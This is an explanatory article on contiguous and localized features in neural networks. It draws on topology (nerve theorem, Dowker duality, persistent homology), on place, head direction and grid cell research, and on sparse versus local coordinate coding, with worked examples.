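# Contiguous features in neural networks: topological and geometric approaches to interpretable representations

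## Features, data manifolds and what it means for a feature to be contiguous

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph, word or sound, into a list of numbers and computes its output from that list. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the individual numbers represent. Many have no obvious meaning because they are large for unrelated inputs. A contiguous feature avoids this problem in a geometric sense, because the inputs for which it is large form one connected region of the data. The idea draws on neuroscience and on topology, the mathematical study of the properties that shapes keep when they are bent or stretched.

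### The activation matrix and its vocabulary

Suppose a network describes each of a thousand photographs with 256 numbers. The activation matrix, *M*, arranges them in a table, with a row for each photograph and a column for each of the 256 numbers. Each row is a sample, meaning one input as the network represents it, and each column is a feature. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is how strongly feature *j* responds to sample *i*. Entries here are never negative, so zero means no response. A supermarket's sales records have the same form, with quantities as entries, where a row shows what one customer buys and a column shows who buys one product.

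A feature is a number, and it may not have a meaning that a person could state. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore distinguish features from concepts, which are characteristics that people can put into words, such as "mentions a cat". They call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Most individual neurons in language models are not interpretable in this sense because they are polysemantic, which means that each responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

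The set of inputs to which a feature responds is its receptive field. A smoke alarm's receptive field, for example, includes house fires and burnt toast. The term comes from neuroscience. Mulas and Tran (2017), in *Minimal Embedding Dimensions of Connected Neural Codes*, define it mathematically as a set *U*ᵢ of stimuli such that neuron *i* fires exactly when the stimulus lies in *U*ᵢ. Real responses vary in strength, and Curto, Itskov and colleagues (2012), in *The neural ring*, follow the common practice of using "receptive field" both for the graded response and for the set of stimuli where the response is above zero. In an artificial network, the response may become tiny without ever reaching zero, so getting a definite set requires a cut-off, such as one per cent of the feature's largest value.

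An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an input *x* into a list of features *z*, and a decoder, which produces a reconstruction of *x* from *z* alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, so it doesn't require labeled data.

In the classic autoencoder, the list *z* is much shorter than the input, which forces compression. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have a list longer than the input, but only a few entries can be active at a time. The rationale is that a large collection of text covers many subjects, while any one sentence covers very few. Researchers usually train SAEs on the internal activations of another network, typically a language model. Peng and colleagues report that early work found features with clear meanings, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers".

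One way to keep the entries few is the L1 penalty, which adds the sum of their absolute values to the training loss:

loss = ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … )

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which favors setting an entry to zero when the reconstruction is nearly as good without it. Another method, TopK, keeps the *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Both aim at sparsity, which means that few features are active for each sample, or that each feature is active on few samples.

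### The data manifold

Saying that a feature's inputs belong together requires a notion of which inputs are neighbours. That notion usually comes from the shape of the data.

A greyscale image of a handwritten 7, 28 pixels by 28, consists of 784 numbers, so it is a single point in a 784-dimensional space. Almost every other point in that space looks like television static. Rotating the 7 slightly moves the point a short distance, and rotating it through 360 degrees brings the point back to where it started, so the rotated images lie on a closed loop. The loop may bend through hundreds of dimensions, but topologically it is a circle, and one number, the angle, specifies an image's position on it.

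This circle is an example of a data manifold, a low-dimensional, usually curved set on or near which the data lie. *Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (van Hulst, Tomczak and colleagues, 2026) describes a manifold as a space that looks flat close up but may have a different overall shape. For example, a short piece of a circle resembles a piece of a line, but the whole circle closes on itself. The definition includes "near" because measurement noise pushes real data off the ideal curve.

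For their experiment with rotated digits, van Hulst and colleagues chose 6 and 7, which look different at every angle. The choice of digit affects the result. In *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation*, Kalinin (2026) trained autoencoders that encode each image of a rotated digit as two numbers. The digits 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down, and their codes formed a ring that each digit went around twice in a full turn. Images half a turn apart had codes only 0.17 to 0.67 units apart on average, compared with 2.7 to 2.8 for images a quarter turn apart. A feature that responds to an 8 at 10 degrees and again at 190 degrees therefore looks scattered by rotation angle, although it is responding to nearby points on the ring.

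In Kalinin's results, the 3 also went round twice when one autoencoder handled the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 together, even though an upside-down 3 is not a 3. The arrangement inside a network can thus differ from the arrangement of the inputs. A feature might be contiguous in one and broken in the other, so any claim of contiguity has to specify the space in which it holds.

Some data sets may not have a manifold in the strict sense. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show curved arrangements of days of the week, colours and ages inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B, with the days forming a cycle. They admit in a footnote that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in hope, and that whether real representations meet the mathematical definition remains open. Researchers have to infer a manifold for language, whereas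 they know the one for rotated digits in advance because they constructed it.

### Connected, localized and convex

Saying that a feature responds to "one region" may refer to any of three properties, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

A receptive field is contiguous, or **connected**, if one can travel between any two of its members without leaving it. This definition needs some adjustment for real data, because a finite set of samples is a set of separate points. The standard remedy is to link each sample to its nearest neighbours and check whether a chain of links inside the receptive field joins every pair of members. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) measures a related property using ten neighbours per sample. Too few links split a region that is actually connected, and too many start to bridge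 real gaps, so whether a region counts as connected depends on the chosen scale.

A receptive field is **localized** if its members lie close together. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) describes localized fields as ones that respond to a small neighbourhood of the possible inputs. On a circle, the mean resultant length measures how localized a field is. Each input has an arrow that points towards the input's angle and is as long as the feature's response. The score is the length of the arrows' vector sum divided by their total length. It is 1 if the whole response falls at a single angle and 0 if the response is even all the way round.

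The score does not measure whether a receptive field is connected. A feature that responds equally to every angle from 0 to 300 degrees has a connected receptive field, but scores only 0.19 because the field covers most of the circle. A feature that responds only to angles from 15 to 25 degrees and from 55 to 65 degrees has a receptive field in two pieces, yet it scores 0.94, about the same as an unbroken arc 70 degrees wide. Small stray responses also lower the score fairly little. A feature with 95 per cent of its response at one angle and 5 per cent at the opposite angle still scores 0.90. Any measure of spread that averages over the response has some of this weakness, though a stricter limit on the spread allows only smaller gaps and strays.

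A receptive field is **convex** if it contains everything that lies between its members. Convexity is relevant here because the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has argued that natural human concepts occupy convex regions of a mental space. Tětková and colleagues distinguish two senses of "between", along the straight line through the surrounding space and along the shortest route on the manifold. In the first sense, no arc of a circle is convex, because the straight line between its ends leaves the circle. In the second, a 50-degree arc is convex but a 300-degree arc is not, because the shortest route between its ends runs through the missing 60 degrees.

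| Receptive field on the circle | Connected? | Localized? (score) | Convex along the circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arc, 50° wide | yes | yes (0.97) | yes |
| One arc, 300° wide | yes | no (0.19) | no |
| Two arcs, each 10° wide, centres 40° apart | no | yes (0.94) | no |

Convexity along the manifold is a stronger condition than connectedness, since a set that contains a route between every two of its members must be connected. The converse holds on a straight line, where every connected set is an interval, and Mulas and Tran note that connected and convex neural codes coincide in one dimension. It fails on a circle, as the 300-degree arc shows, and in a plane, where a horseshoe is connected but not convex. Tětková and colleagues point out that a region can pass the straight-line test even when its data lie in two separate pieces, because the test also counts the empty space between them.

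### Six inputs on a circle

A very small example is enough to separate contiguity from sparsity. Take six inputs evenly spaced on a circle, for instance a handwritten 7 turned by 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees, and number them 1 to 6. There are also six features, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). In design A, feature *j* responds to inputs *j* and *j* + 1. In design B, it responds to inputs *j* and *j* + 2. The numbering wraps round, so input 1 comes after input 6. The two activation matrices, with inputs as rows and features as columns, are:

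```
              Design A                 Design B
          1  2  3  4  5  6         1  2  3  4  5  6
input 1   1  0  0  0  0  1         1  0  0  0  1  0
input 2   1  1  0  0  0  0         0  1  0  0  0  1
input 3   0  1  1  0  0  0         1  0  1  0  0  0
input 4   0  0  1  1  0  0         0  1  0  1  0  0
input 5   0  0  0  1  1  0         0  0  1  0  1  0
input 6   0  0  0  0  1  1         0  0  0  1  0  1
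```

Each column in both designs contains two ones, so each feature responds to two inputs. Each row also contains two ones, so each input activates two features. The total activation is 12 in both designs, so they have the same L1 penalty, and both satisfy a TopK rule with *K* = 2.

Only design A has contiguous features. Its feature 1 responds to the upright 7 and to the 7 turned by 60 degrees, which are neighbours on the circle. Feature 1 of design B responds to the upright 7 and to the 7 turned by 120 degrees, but not to the one between them, and every other feature in design B has the same kind of gap. This result depends on linking each input only to the inputs on either side of it. If each input were linked to its four nearest, design B's features would also be contiguous, which is another instance of the problem of scale. Design B's features are also more spread out, with a score of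 0.50 against 0.87 for design A. Because design A's features are both connected and more localized, the example does not separate the two properties, but it does show that sparse features need not have either.

### The proposal

In *Learning Coherent Representations*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gaukstad, Vaupel and colleagues propose that training should favour features like those of design A. Their model is the brain, where some neurons respond only when an animal faces within a particular range of directions. They define a property of the activation matrix called coherence, which requires, among other things, that the samples activating a feature lie close together and that the features active for a sample do too. A training loss based on this property, COH, can be added to any network layer whose activations are never negative. They contrast coherence,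 which limits which samples a feature responds to, with sparsity, which limits how many. If the data lie on a circle, coherent features should cover it with arcs that may overlap. Gaukstad and colleagues describe the aim as contiguous regions, but their definition limits a kind of variance, which is a measure of spread. Strictly, then, COH trains for localized features, and how far these are also connected has to be checked in each case.

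## How overlapping receptive fields reveal the shape of a space

The brain cells that inspired coherence have overlapping receptive fields. As an animal turns its head, a neuron tuned to one direction is still firing when the neuron tuned to the next direction starts. If the receptive fields are contiguous and overlap in a simple enough way, a list of which neurons fire together is enough to work out the overall shape of what they represent, such as whether it is a line or a ring.

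### Place cells, head direction cells and grid cells

A place cell is typically silent until the animal's head enters one region of its surroundings, the cell's place field. John O'Keefe discovered these cells in 1971. They were identified first in rats and later in bats and humans, according to the review *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location*. A single active place cell shows only that the animal is somewhere in that cell's place field, but if two are active at once, the animal must be where their fields overlap.

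A head direction cell fires most when the head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is standing. Its response has a single peak roughly 60 to 150 degrees wide, according to *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*. A cell that prefers west fires at the same intermediate rate for north-west and south-west, so its rate alone can't distinguish them. A second cell that prefers north can, because it fires more for north-west than for south-west. *Why acute unilateral vestibular midbrain lesions rarely manifest with rotational vertigo* states more generally that estimating the heading takes several cells.

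Grid cells, which the Mosers discovered, each fire at many separate spots in a room, and the spots form a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but the lattices are shifted relative to one another. If a rat moves one lattice step, every cell in the module returns to its previous firing rate. The module therefore represents the rat's position within one tile of a repeating pattern, but not which tile the rat is in.

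A rat that leaves a tile across one edge enters the next tile at the opposite edge. Because the module's activity repeats in every tile, those two edges are effectively the same place, and gluing each pair of opposite edges together turns the tile into a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Curto (2016), in *What can topology tell us about the neural code?*, points out that each grid cell has only one patch on this torus, so a cell whose patches are scattered across the room is contiguous on the torus. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (2025) unrolls the torus into a plane of parallelogram tiles to recover a position in the room.

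### The nerve theorem

Getting a shape from overlaps requires a way to build shapes from lists. A simplicial complex is a shape built from points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts, which are together called simplices. Formally, it is a collection of non-empty finite sets of vertices that also contains every non-empty subset of each set in it. A set of two vertices represents an edge and a set of three represents a solid triangle, so a triangle always comes with its edges and corners. If the collection contains the three edges but not the three-vertex set, the triangle is hollow and forms a loop.

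The nerve of a collection of receptive fields is the simplicial complex with one vertex for each field and a simplex for each group of fields that have a stimulus in common. Take three head direction cells whose fields together cover the circle:

- *P* responds from 0 to 140 degrees.
- *Q* responds from 120 to 260 degrees.
- *R* responds from 240 degrees, through 360, to 20 degrees.

Each pair of fields overlaps by 20 degrees, but no direction lies in all three. The nerve is therefore a hollow triangle. It has one loop, like the circle, but contains no information about the fields' angles or widths.

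The nerve theorem gives conditions under which this always works. Curto calls a cover "good" if every non-empty intersection of its sets, including each set on its own, is contractible. A contractible set can shrink continuously to a point within itself, so it is in one piece and has no holes. For a good cover of a reasonably well-behaved space by open sets, the nerve is homotopy equivalent to the space, so the two have the same number of components, loops and enclosed cavities. Homotopy equivalence is a loose kind of sameness, under which a ring-shaped corridor is equivalent to a circle because it can shrink to one without tearing. *A Unified View on the Functorial Nerve Theorem and its Variations* (2022) gives the extra conditions that closed sets need.

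If *P* also responds from 245 to 255 degrees, its field is in two pieces and the cover is no longer good. All three cells are active at 250 degrees, which adds the solid triangle to the nerve and fills in the loop, changing the apparent shape from a ring to a disc. The mean resultant length, which measures how localized a field is, falls only from 0.77 to 0.65 for *P*, so a feature can look reasonably well tuned and still distort the apparent shape.

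Whether the stray patch changes the nerve depends on where it falls. A patch between 185 and 195 degrees would leave the nerve unchanged, because only *Q* is otherwise active there and *P* and *Q* already overlap elsewhere. A good cover is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for the nerve to recover the right shape.

Contiguous fields do not guarantee a good cover either. Two arcs, each 200 degrees wide and centered on opposite points, cover the circle and overlap at both ends. Their nerve is a single edge, with no loop, because two overlapping sets are joined by one edge even if they overlap in two places. Curto gives a similar example with three sets covering a ring. Convex fields avoid the problem, since any overlap of convex sets is convex and therefore contractible. On a circle, every arc only needs to be narrower than 180 degrees, as the fields of head direction cells usually are.

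### Recovering a space from co-firing alone

Building the nerve doesn't require knowing where the fields are, because if a group of place cells fires at the same time, their fields must have a point in common. Curto and Itskov (2008), in *Cell Groups Reveal Structure of Stimulus Space*, used this fact to ask what a brain could learn about a room from the firing of its own place cells, without separately measuring the animal's position. They counted cells as firing together if all of them fired well above their background rate within the same quarter of a second.

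Curto and Itskov tested the method on simulated rats, which wandered for 50 minutes around square boxes with zero to four holes in the floor. In each of 300 trials, 70 randomly placed circular fields covered each box. They computed the number of components, loops and three kinds of higher-dimensional hole from the simulated spikes alone, and counted a trial as correct only if all five numbers matched the box. Almost every trial was correct with little noise. Accuracy was very high when 5 per cent of each cell's spikes occurred at random times, and more than half of the trials were correct at 10 per cent.

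The simulations were designed to meet the theorem's conditions, with convex fields that covered the whole box and holes wider than the fields. The results show that the method can withstand noise, but Curto and Itskov leave open whether brains use anything like it. They also recovered distances, which the nerve does not encode, by treating two groups of cells as close together if they shared most of their members. With 90 cells, the average error was 3.6 per cent of the box's side length.

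Real place cells do not always meet the conditions, because 5 to 10 per cent of them have two separate fields in a box about a metre across. Curto and Itskov split each such cell into two imaginary cells, one for each field. To find these cells, they list all the co-firing groups that contain a given cell and link any two groups that differ by a single member. If the linked groups form separate clusters, each cluster corresponds to a separate field. With 140 fields in the box, this kept the results accurate even when a tenth of the cells had two fields.

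For the remedy to work, each location must lie in at least two fields, so that the activity of other cells can distinguish the two places. It would fail with only *P*, *Q* and *R*, because the group *PQR*, which fires in the stray patch, differs by one member from *PQ*, which fires at the edge of *P*'s main field. The two parts of *P*'s field would therefore look connected.

The shape of a space is harder to recover from overlapping receptive fields when the space is large. *Combinatorial geometry of neural codes, neural data analysis, and neural networks* (2022) reports that place cells have several fields in large environments, with no apparent relationship between them. *Topology of cognitive maps* (2022) reports that some place fields contain holes, which also violates the theorem's conditions.

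### Dowker duality

The nerve has a vertex for each feature. Exchanging the roles of features and samples gives a second complex, with a vertex for each sample and a simplex for each group of samples that activate a common feature. In a supermarket's records, for example, products form a simplex if a customer buys them all, and customers form a simplex if they all buy a product in common.

In 1952 the mathematician Clifford Dowker proved that, for any yes/no matrix, these two complexes have the same number of components, loops and higher-dimensional holes. Yoon (2024), in *Short, new proofs of Dowker duality*, notes that later work strengthened this to homotopy equivalence. One of Yoon's examples is a matrix with four rows and four columns, which could describe the following shoppers:

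| Customer | Bread | Milk | Eggs | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cem | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dee | no | yes | no | yes |

In the complex of products, bread, milk and eggs form a hollow triangle, because each pair has a buyer but nobody buys all three. An edge connects tea to milk. In the complex of customers, Ben, Cem and Dee form a solid triangle because all three buy milk. An edge connects Ann to Ben, who both buy bread, and another connects Ann to Cem, who both buy eggs. The two complexes look different, but each is in one piece and has one loop.

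The nerve theorem gives a short proof, which Gaukstad and colleagues attribute to Anders Björner. Each customer's basket is a simplex in the complex of products, and together the baskets cover that complex. Any group of baskets overlaps in the products that everyone in the group buys. This overlap is either empty or a single solid simplex, which is contractible, so the baskets form a good cover. Their nerve has a vertex for each customer and a simplex for each group of customers with a product in common, so it is the complex of customers.

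The argument holds whichever entries of the matrix are yes, so it applies to both designs with six inputs on a circle. In design A, each feature responds to two neighbouring inputs, while in design B, each responds to two inputs with a gap between them. No feature in either design responds to three inputs, and no input activates three features, so the complexes have only vertices and edges.

| | Inputs that share a feature | Features that share an input | Shape of both complexes |
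|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 | one hexagon |
| Design B | 1–3, 3–5, 5–1, 2–4, 4–6, 6–2 | 1–3, 3–5, 5–1, 2–4, 4–6, 6–2 | two separate hollow triangles |

Design A gives a single loop for both inputs and features, which is correct because the inputs lie on a circle. Design B also gives the same shape for both, but the shape is wrong, and anyone who saw only its matrix would conclude that the data came from two unrelated rings of three inputs each. The two complexes must have the same shape whatever the features are like, but here only contiguous features make that shape match the circle. A match between samples and features is therefore weak evidence about the data unless something else ties the samples to the true arrangement of the inputs.

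### From yes/no to graded responses

The activations of an artificial network are graded, so one option is to choose a threshold, count every activation above it as a yes, and build the two complexes. Dowker duality then holds at every threshold, and *A functorial Dowker theorem and persistent homology of asymmetric networks* (2016) proves that the matches at different thresholds are consistent. But thresholding discards how much activation strength differs between two samples.

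The Vietoris–Rips filtration uses distances instead. It treats each row of the activation matrix as a point and, at scale *t*, forms a simplex from every group of points in which no two are more than 2*t* apart. As *t* grows, simplices appear and never disappear, so the complexes form a nested series, called a filtration. Components merge, and loops appear and later fill in. A persistence diagram plots each component, loop or cavity as a dot whose coordinates are the scales at which it appears and disappears, and a barcode draws each as a bar between those two scales. Long-lived features usually reflect the shape of the data, while short-lived ones often come from noise or uneven sampling.

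For example, take six evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1:

- Below *t* = 0.5 the points are separate.
- At *t* = 0.5 each point joins its two neighbours, which creates a hexagon and therefore a loop.
- At about *t* = 0.87 each point also joins the points two steps away, and solid triangles fill in the loop. These triangles happen to form the surface of an octahedron, so a cavity appears that has nothing to do with the circle.
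- At *t* = 1 opposite points join and the cavity disappears.

The loop lasts for 0.37 units of scale and the spurious cavity for 0.13. The difference is modest with only six points, but more points on the circle would make the loop appear at a smaller scale and last longer.

The filtration uses only pairwise distances, so it can differ from Dowker's complexes even for a yes/no matrix. In design B, the rows for inputs 1, 3 and 5 are all the same distance apart, so their edges appear at the same time as the solid triangle and the triangle is never hollow.

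### Finding the circle and the torus in recordings

Recordings from neurons have the same form as an activation matrix, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell. Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017), in *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, analysed recordings from mice moving freely in a box and found a circular feature without using behavioural data. Position on that circle corresponded closely to head direction. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (2026) reports a stricter test on seven head direction cells, using a method that was not given their preferred directions. Seven cells can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, if rotations and reversals count as the same, and the method found the correct one.

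A torus is harder to detect because it takes many more cells to cover a surface than a ring. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats with high-density silicon probes and identified six grid modules of 66 to 189 cells. They left out cells that also responded to head direction. For each module, they kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, reduced the firing rates to six dimensions, and computed the barcode from 1,200 representative points.

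A torus has one component, two loops (one through the hole and one around it) and one cavity. While the rats searched for food in an open square arena, all six modules had four long bars, one for each of these features. The bars lasted longer than any from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, in which Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount. A square arena has no loops or cavities, so the torus did not come from the arena's shape.

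Most cells fired at a single location on the torus, and that location barely changed when the rats moved from the arena to a wheel-shaped track. A cell's locations in the two environments were on average 31.5 degrees apart, compared with 135.8 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells. In five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted a cell's firing in the arena better than the rat's physical position did. The torus also appeared in five modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later found toroidal activity in mice running on a wheel with their heads held still.

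A barcode does not prove that a shape is a torus, because a sphere with two circles attached at a point also has one component, two loops and one cavity, as Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025) point out in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*. They reanalysed Gardner and colleagues' data with a stricter test, which checks whether the two loops combine to form the surface around the cavity, as they do on a torus but not on the sphere with circles. Of the 27 combinations of module and condition, 24 had barcodes that matched a torus and 17 passed the stricter test. Ivshina and colleagues suggest that too few cells, mixed cell types or their own subsampling may explain most of the failures. Gardner and colleagues did not rely on the barcode alone. Most cells have a single firing location, which is further evidence for a torus.

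The origin of the torus is less certain. Gardner and colleagues found that it persists during sleep, which they take as evidence that it comes from the connections between grid cells. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) found that rhythmic neural activity also plays a key role in whether the torus appears.

### Why the duality no longer comes free

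These analyses treat the rows of the matrix as points. The columns can also be treated as points, one for each cell or feature. They have their own Vietoris–Rips filtration, which may not resemble that of the rows.

Suppose a network represents the angle θ of a rotated digit with two nonnegative features, 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ. The rows form a circle in the plane, so their persistence diagram contains a long-lived loop. But there are only two columns, and two points cannot form a loop. If we record only whether each feature is active, nearly every sample activates both, so Dowker's two complexes still agree, though only because neither has a loop. In design A, by contrast, the rows and the columns both have a loop that appears at *t* = 0.71 and disappears at *t* = 1.

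The proof of Dowker duality breaks down for distances because it depends on a rule that one shared feature is enough to join a group of samples, however many others they share. This rule makes every overlap contractible. Distances depend on all the entries at once, so overlaps defined by them may not be contractible. Gaukstad and colleagues call the comparison of the two filtrations a geometric relaxation of Dowker's setting, and they look for conditions on the matrix that would restore some of the duality. They give two examples of matrices derived from points on a circle. In the first, which closely satisfies their coherence conditions, the rows and columns each have a single prominent loop. In the second, the persistence diagrams of the rows and columns do not match.

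## Why sparsity does not guarantee contiguity, and earlier methods that asked for locality

An L1 penalty is a common way to make features selective, but it does not depend on how the inputs lie relative to one another, so the resulting features need not be contiguous. Machine-learning researchers pointed this out long before sparse autoencoders became a tool for studying language models. In 2009, one group replaced the penalty with a version that depends on distance, and in 2018 another group obtained localized features without any sparsity penalty.

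### What the L1 penalty measures

For a whole data set, the L1 penalty is the weight λ times the sum of all the entries in the activation matrix:

penalty = λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ

Each entry enters this sum separately. A feature that responds with strength 0.8 to ten photographs out of a thousand contributes 8 to the sum, whether those photographs show one cat from slightly different angles or ten unrelated things. Swapping two entries in a column changes which inputs activate the feature, but the sum stays the same. TopK has the same limitation, which is why the two designs for six inputs on a circle tied on both measures.

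Unlike the sparsity penalty, the reconstruction term of the loss depends on which inputs activate a feature, but it only partly constrains those inputs to be similar. The decoder of a sparse autoencoder multiplies each feature's fixed vector by its activation and adds the results. Two inputs that activate the same feature therefore share one component and may differ in everything else. For example, a feature whose vector brightens the top of a photograph helps reconstruct both a beach and an office with strip lighting.

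Sparse coding, an older family of methods that describe each input with a few items from a learned dictionary, is well known for producing localized receptive fields. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces the approach to Olshausen and Field, who learned such dictionaries from small patches of natural images in the 1990s. In that work, "localized" means that a feature's weights cover a small part of the picture, as in a detector for edges in the lower left corner. The pictures that activate this detector can show anything elsewhere, so they may be far apart on the data manifold.

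Even this kind of localization doesn't require a sparsity penalty. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) trained small networks to distinguish two kinds of random signal that differed in how far their correlations extended. The neurons' weights became concentrated in one place when the signal's values were close to one of two extremes, but not when they followed a bell curve.

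### Local coordinate coding

Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009), in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, arrived at locality while trying to learn a complicated function of high-dimensional inputs from few labeled examples. They used plentiful unlabeled data to find new coordinates for the inputs, chosen so that a linear function of those coordinates would be accurate enough.

The method starts with a set of anchor points *v*₁, *v*₂, … in the same space as the inputs. It approximates each input *x* by a weighted combination of anchors,

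*x̂* = *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + …

where the weights add up to 1. These weights are the features. To estimate a smooth function *f* at *x*, the method takes the same weighted combination of the function's values at the anchors. The linearization lemma limits the error of that estimate:

|*f*(*x*) − (*z*₁*f*(*v*₁) + *z*₂*f*(*v*₂) + …)| ≤ *a*‖*x* − *x̂*‖ + *b*(|*z*₁|‖*v*₁ − *x̂*‖² + |*z*₂|‖*v*₂ − *x̂*‖² + …)

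The constant *a* limits how steep *f* is, and *b* limits how quickly its slope changes. The first term on the right is small if the reconstruction is good. The second is small only if the code is local, meaning that every anchor with a sizeable weight lies close to the input.

Yu and Zhang give the full proof, which is short, in *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*. Moving from *x* to *x̂* changes *f* by at most *a*‖*x* − *x̂*‖. The value of *f* at an anchor is *f*(*x̂*), plus the slope at *x̂* times the step from *x̂* to the anchor, plus an error of at most *b* times the squared length of that step. In the weighted sum over all the anchors, the *f*(*x̂*) terms add up to *f*(*x̂*) because the weights sum to 1, and the slope terms cancel because *x̂* is the weighted average of the anchors. Only the curvature errors remain, and they grow with the square of the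 distance from *x̂* to the anchors.

An example on a line shows how this differs from sparsity. The anchors are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the function is *f*(*x*) = *x*². The input 1.5 is halfway between anchors 1 and 2, but also halfway between anchors 0 and 3.

| Anchors used, with weight ½ each | Reconstruction | L1 sum | Distance-weighted sum | Estimate of 1.5² = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
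| 0 and 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Both codes have two active features and reconstruct the input exactly. They also have the same L1 sum, because non-negative weights that add up to 1 always have an L1 sum of 1, whichever anchors they belong to. Their distance-weighted sums differ by a factor of nine, and for this function each sum equals the error of the estimate. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, the L1 penalty can favour a distant anchor. For example, half of anchor 3 alone gives 1.5 with an L1 sum of only 0.5.

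Local codes have to be sparse if the anchors are reasonably spread out, because only a few anchors can be close to any one input. Yu and Zhang make this precise for data on a manifold of dimension *m*. They cover the manifold with balls of radius ε, place an anchor at the centre of each ball, and add *m* more anchors around each centre, one for each dimension of the manifold. An input needs only the nearest centre and its *m* companions, so at most *m* + 1 weights are non-zero. A curved surface therefore needs at most three active features per input, even in a space of 784 dimensions. For a surface, halving ε requires roughly four times as many anchors and cuts the error bound to about a quarter, regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space.

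Sparsity does not guarantee locality. As anchors 0 and 3 show, a code, however sparse, can still use anchors far from the point it encodes.

To learn local codes in practice, Yu and Zhang changed the penalty. For each input, the two objectives are:

- **Sparse coding:** ½‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)
- **Local coordinate coding:** ½‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁|‖*v*₁ − *x*‖² + |*z*₂|‖*v*₂ − *x*‖² + …)

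Each objective also has a term that keeps the anchors from growing too large. The second penalty measures distance from *x* instead of *x̂*, which is easier to compute. Yu and Zhang also allow dropping the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Mairal and colleagues call the result a weighted L1 norm and a practical heuristic for the quantity in the lemma. They also describe a later simplification, locality-constrained linear coding, which uses only the *K* anchors nearest to the input and computes their weights directly.

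The lemma concerns the rows of the activation matrix, which show which anchors describe each input. But distance is symmetric, so the penalty also restricts the columns. For a single anchor, the penalty summed over all inputs is the total squared distance between the anchor and the inputs, weighted by how strongly the anchor describes each input. A low value means that the feature's receptive field is concentrated around its anchor.

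That makes the feature localized but not necessarily contiguous, because the distances are straight lines through the surrounding space. If the manifold folds back close to itself, a feature can respond on both sides of the gap with only a small penalty.

### Tests on a rolled sheet, digits and photographs

Yu and Zhang's first test used a nonlinear function defined on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral in three dimensions. Both methods learned 128 anchors from 50,000 unlabeled points, then used 500 labeled points to fit a linear formula to the resulting codes. Yu and Zhang measured the root mean square error on another 10,000 points.

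| Anchors | Sparse coding | Local coordinate coding |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 128 random points on the roll | 4.394 | 0.499 |
| Learned from the unlabeled points | 4.661 | 0.201 |

With the same fixed anchors, the error of sparse coding was almost nine times that of local coordinate coding, so the difference came from how each method assigned the weights. Learning the anchors more than halved the error for local coordinate coding but did not help sparse coding. Yu and Zhang plotted the distances between points and the anchors used to represent them, and found that sparse coding gave non-zero weights to distant anchors, while local coordinate coding used only nearby ones. The weights in local coordinate coding also tended to be non-negative, although the objective did not require this.

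Averaging the known values at the nearest labeled points, a much simpler method, did better still on this task, with an error of 0.109. But when Yu and Zhang added 253 dimensions of random noise, its error rose to 1.170, compared with 0.669 for local coordinate coding.

The gains were smaller on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Here both methods used the same anchors from sparse coding, and a linear classifier predicted the digit from the code.

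| Number of anchors | Errors with sparse coding | Errors with local coordinate coding |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.96% | 2.64% |
| 1,024 | 2.64% | 2.44% |
| 2,048 | 2.16% | 2.08% |
| 4,096 | 2.02% | 1.90% |

Local coordinate coding made fewer errors than sparse coding at every size, but the difference was at most 32 errors in 10,000 images. Both did far better than a linear classifier on the raw pixels, which got 12 per cent wrong. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, the two methods did almost equally well. In the better of two set-ups, sparse coding got 73.20 per cent correct and local coordinate coding got 73.14 per cent.

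Yu and Zhang argue that the sparse codes for the digits and photographs were already fairly local, so there was little left to gain. Their plots of anchor distances support this. However, the evidence comes from only three data sets, and locality made the most difference on the Swiss roll, which is an artificial shape.

These experiments measured only how well the codes predicted a number or a label. They are good evidence that a code can be sparse without being local, and that the difference can matter for a linear model. But they didn't test whether a person could say what a feature stood for, so they don't show whether local features are easier to understand.

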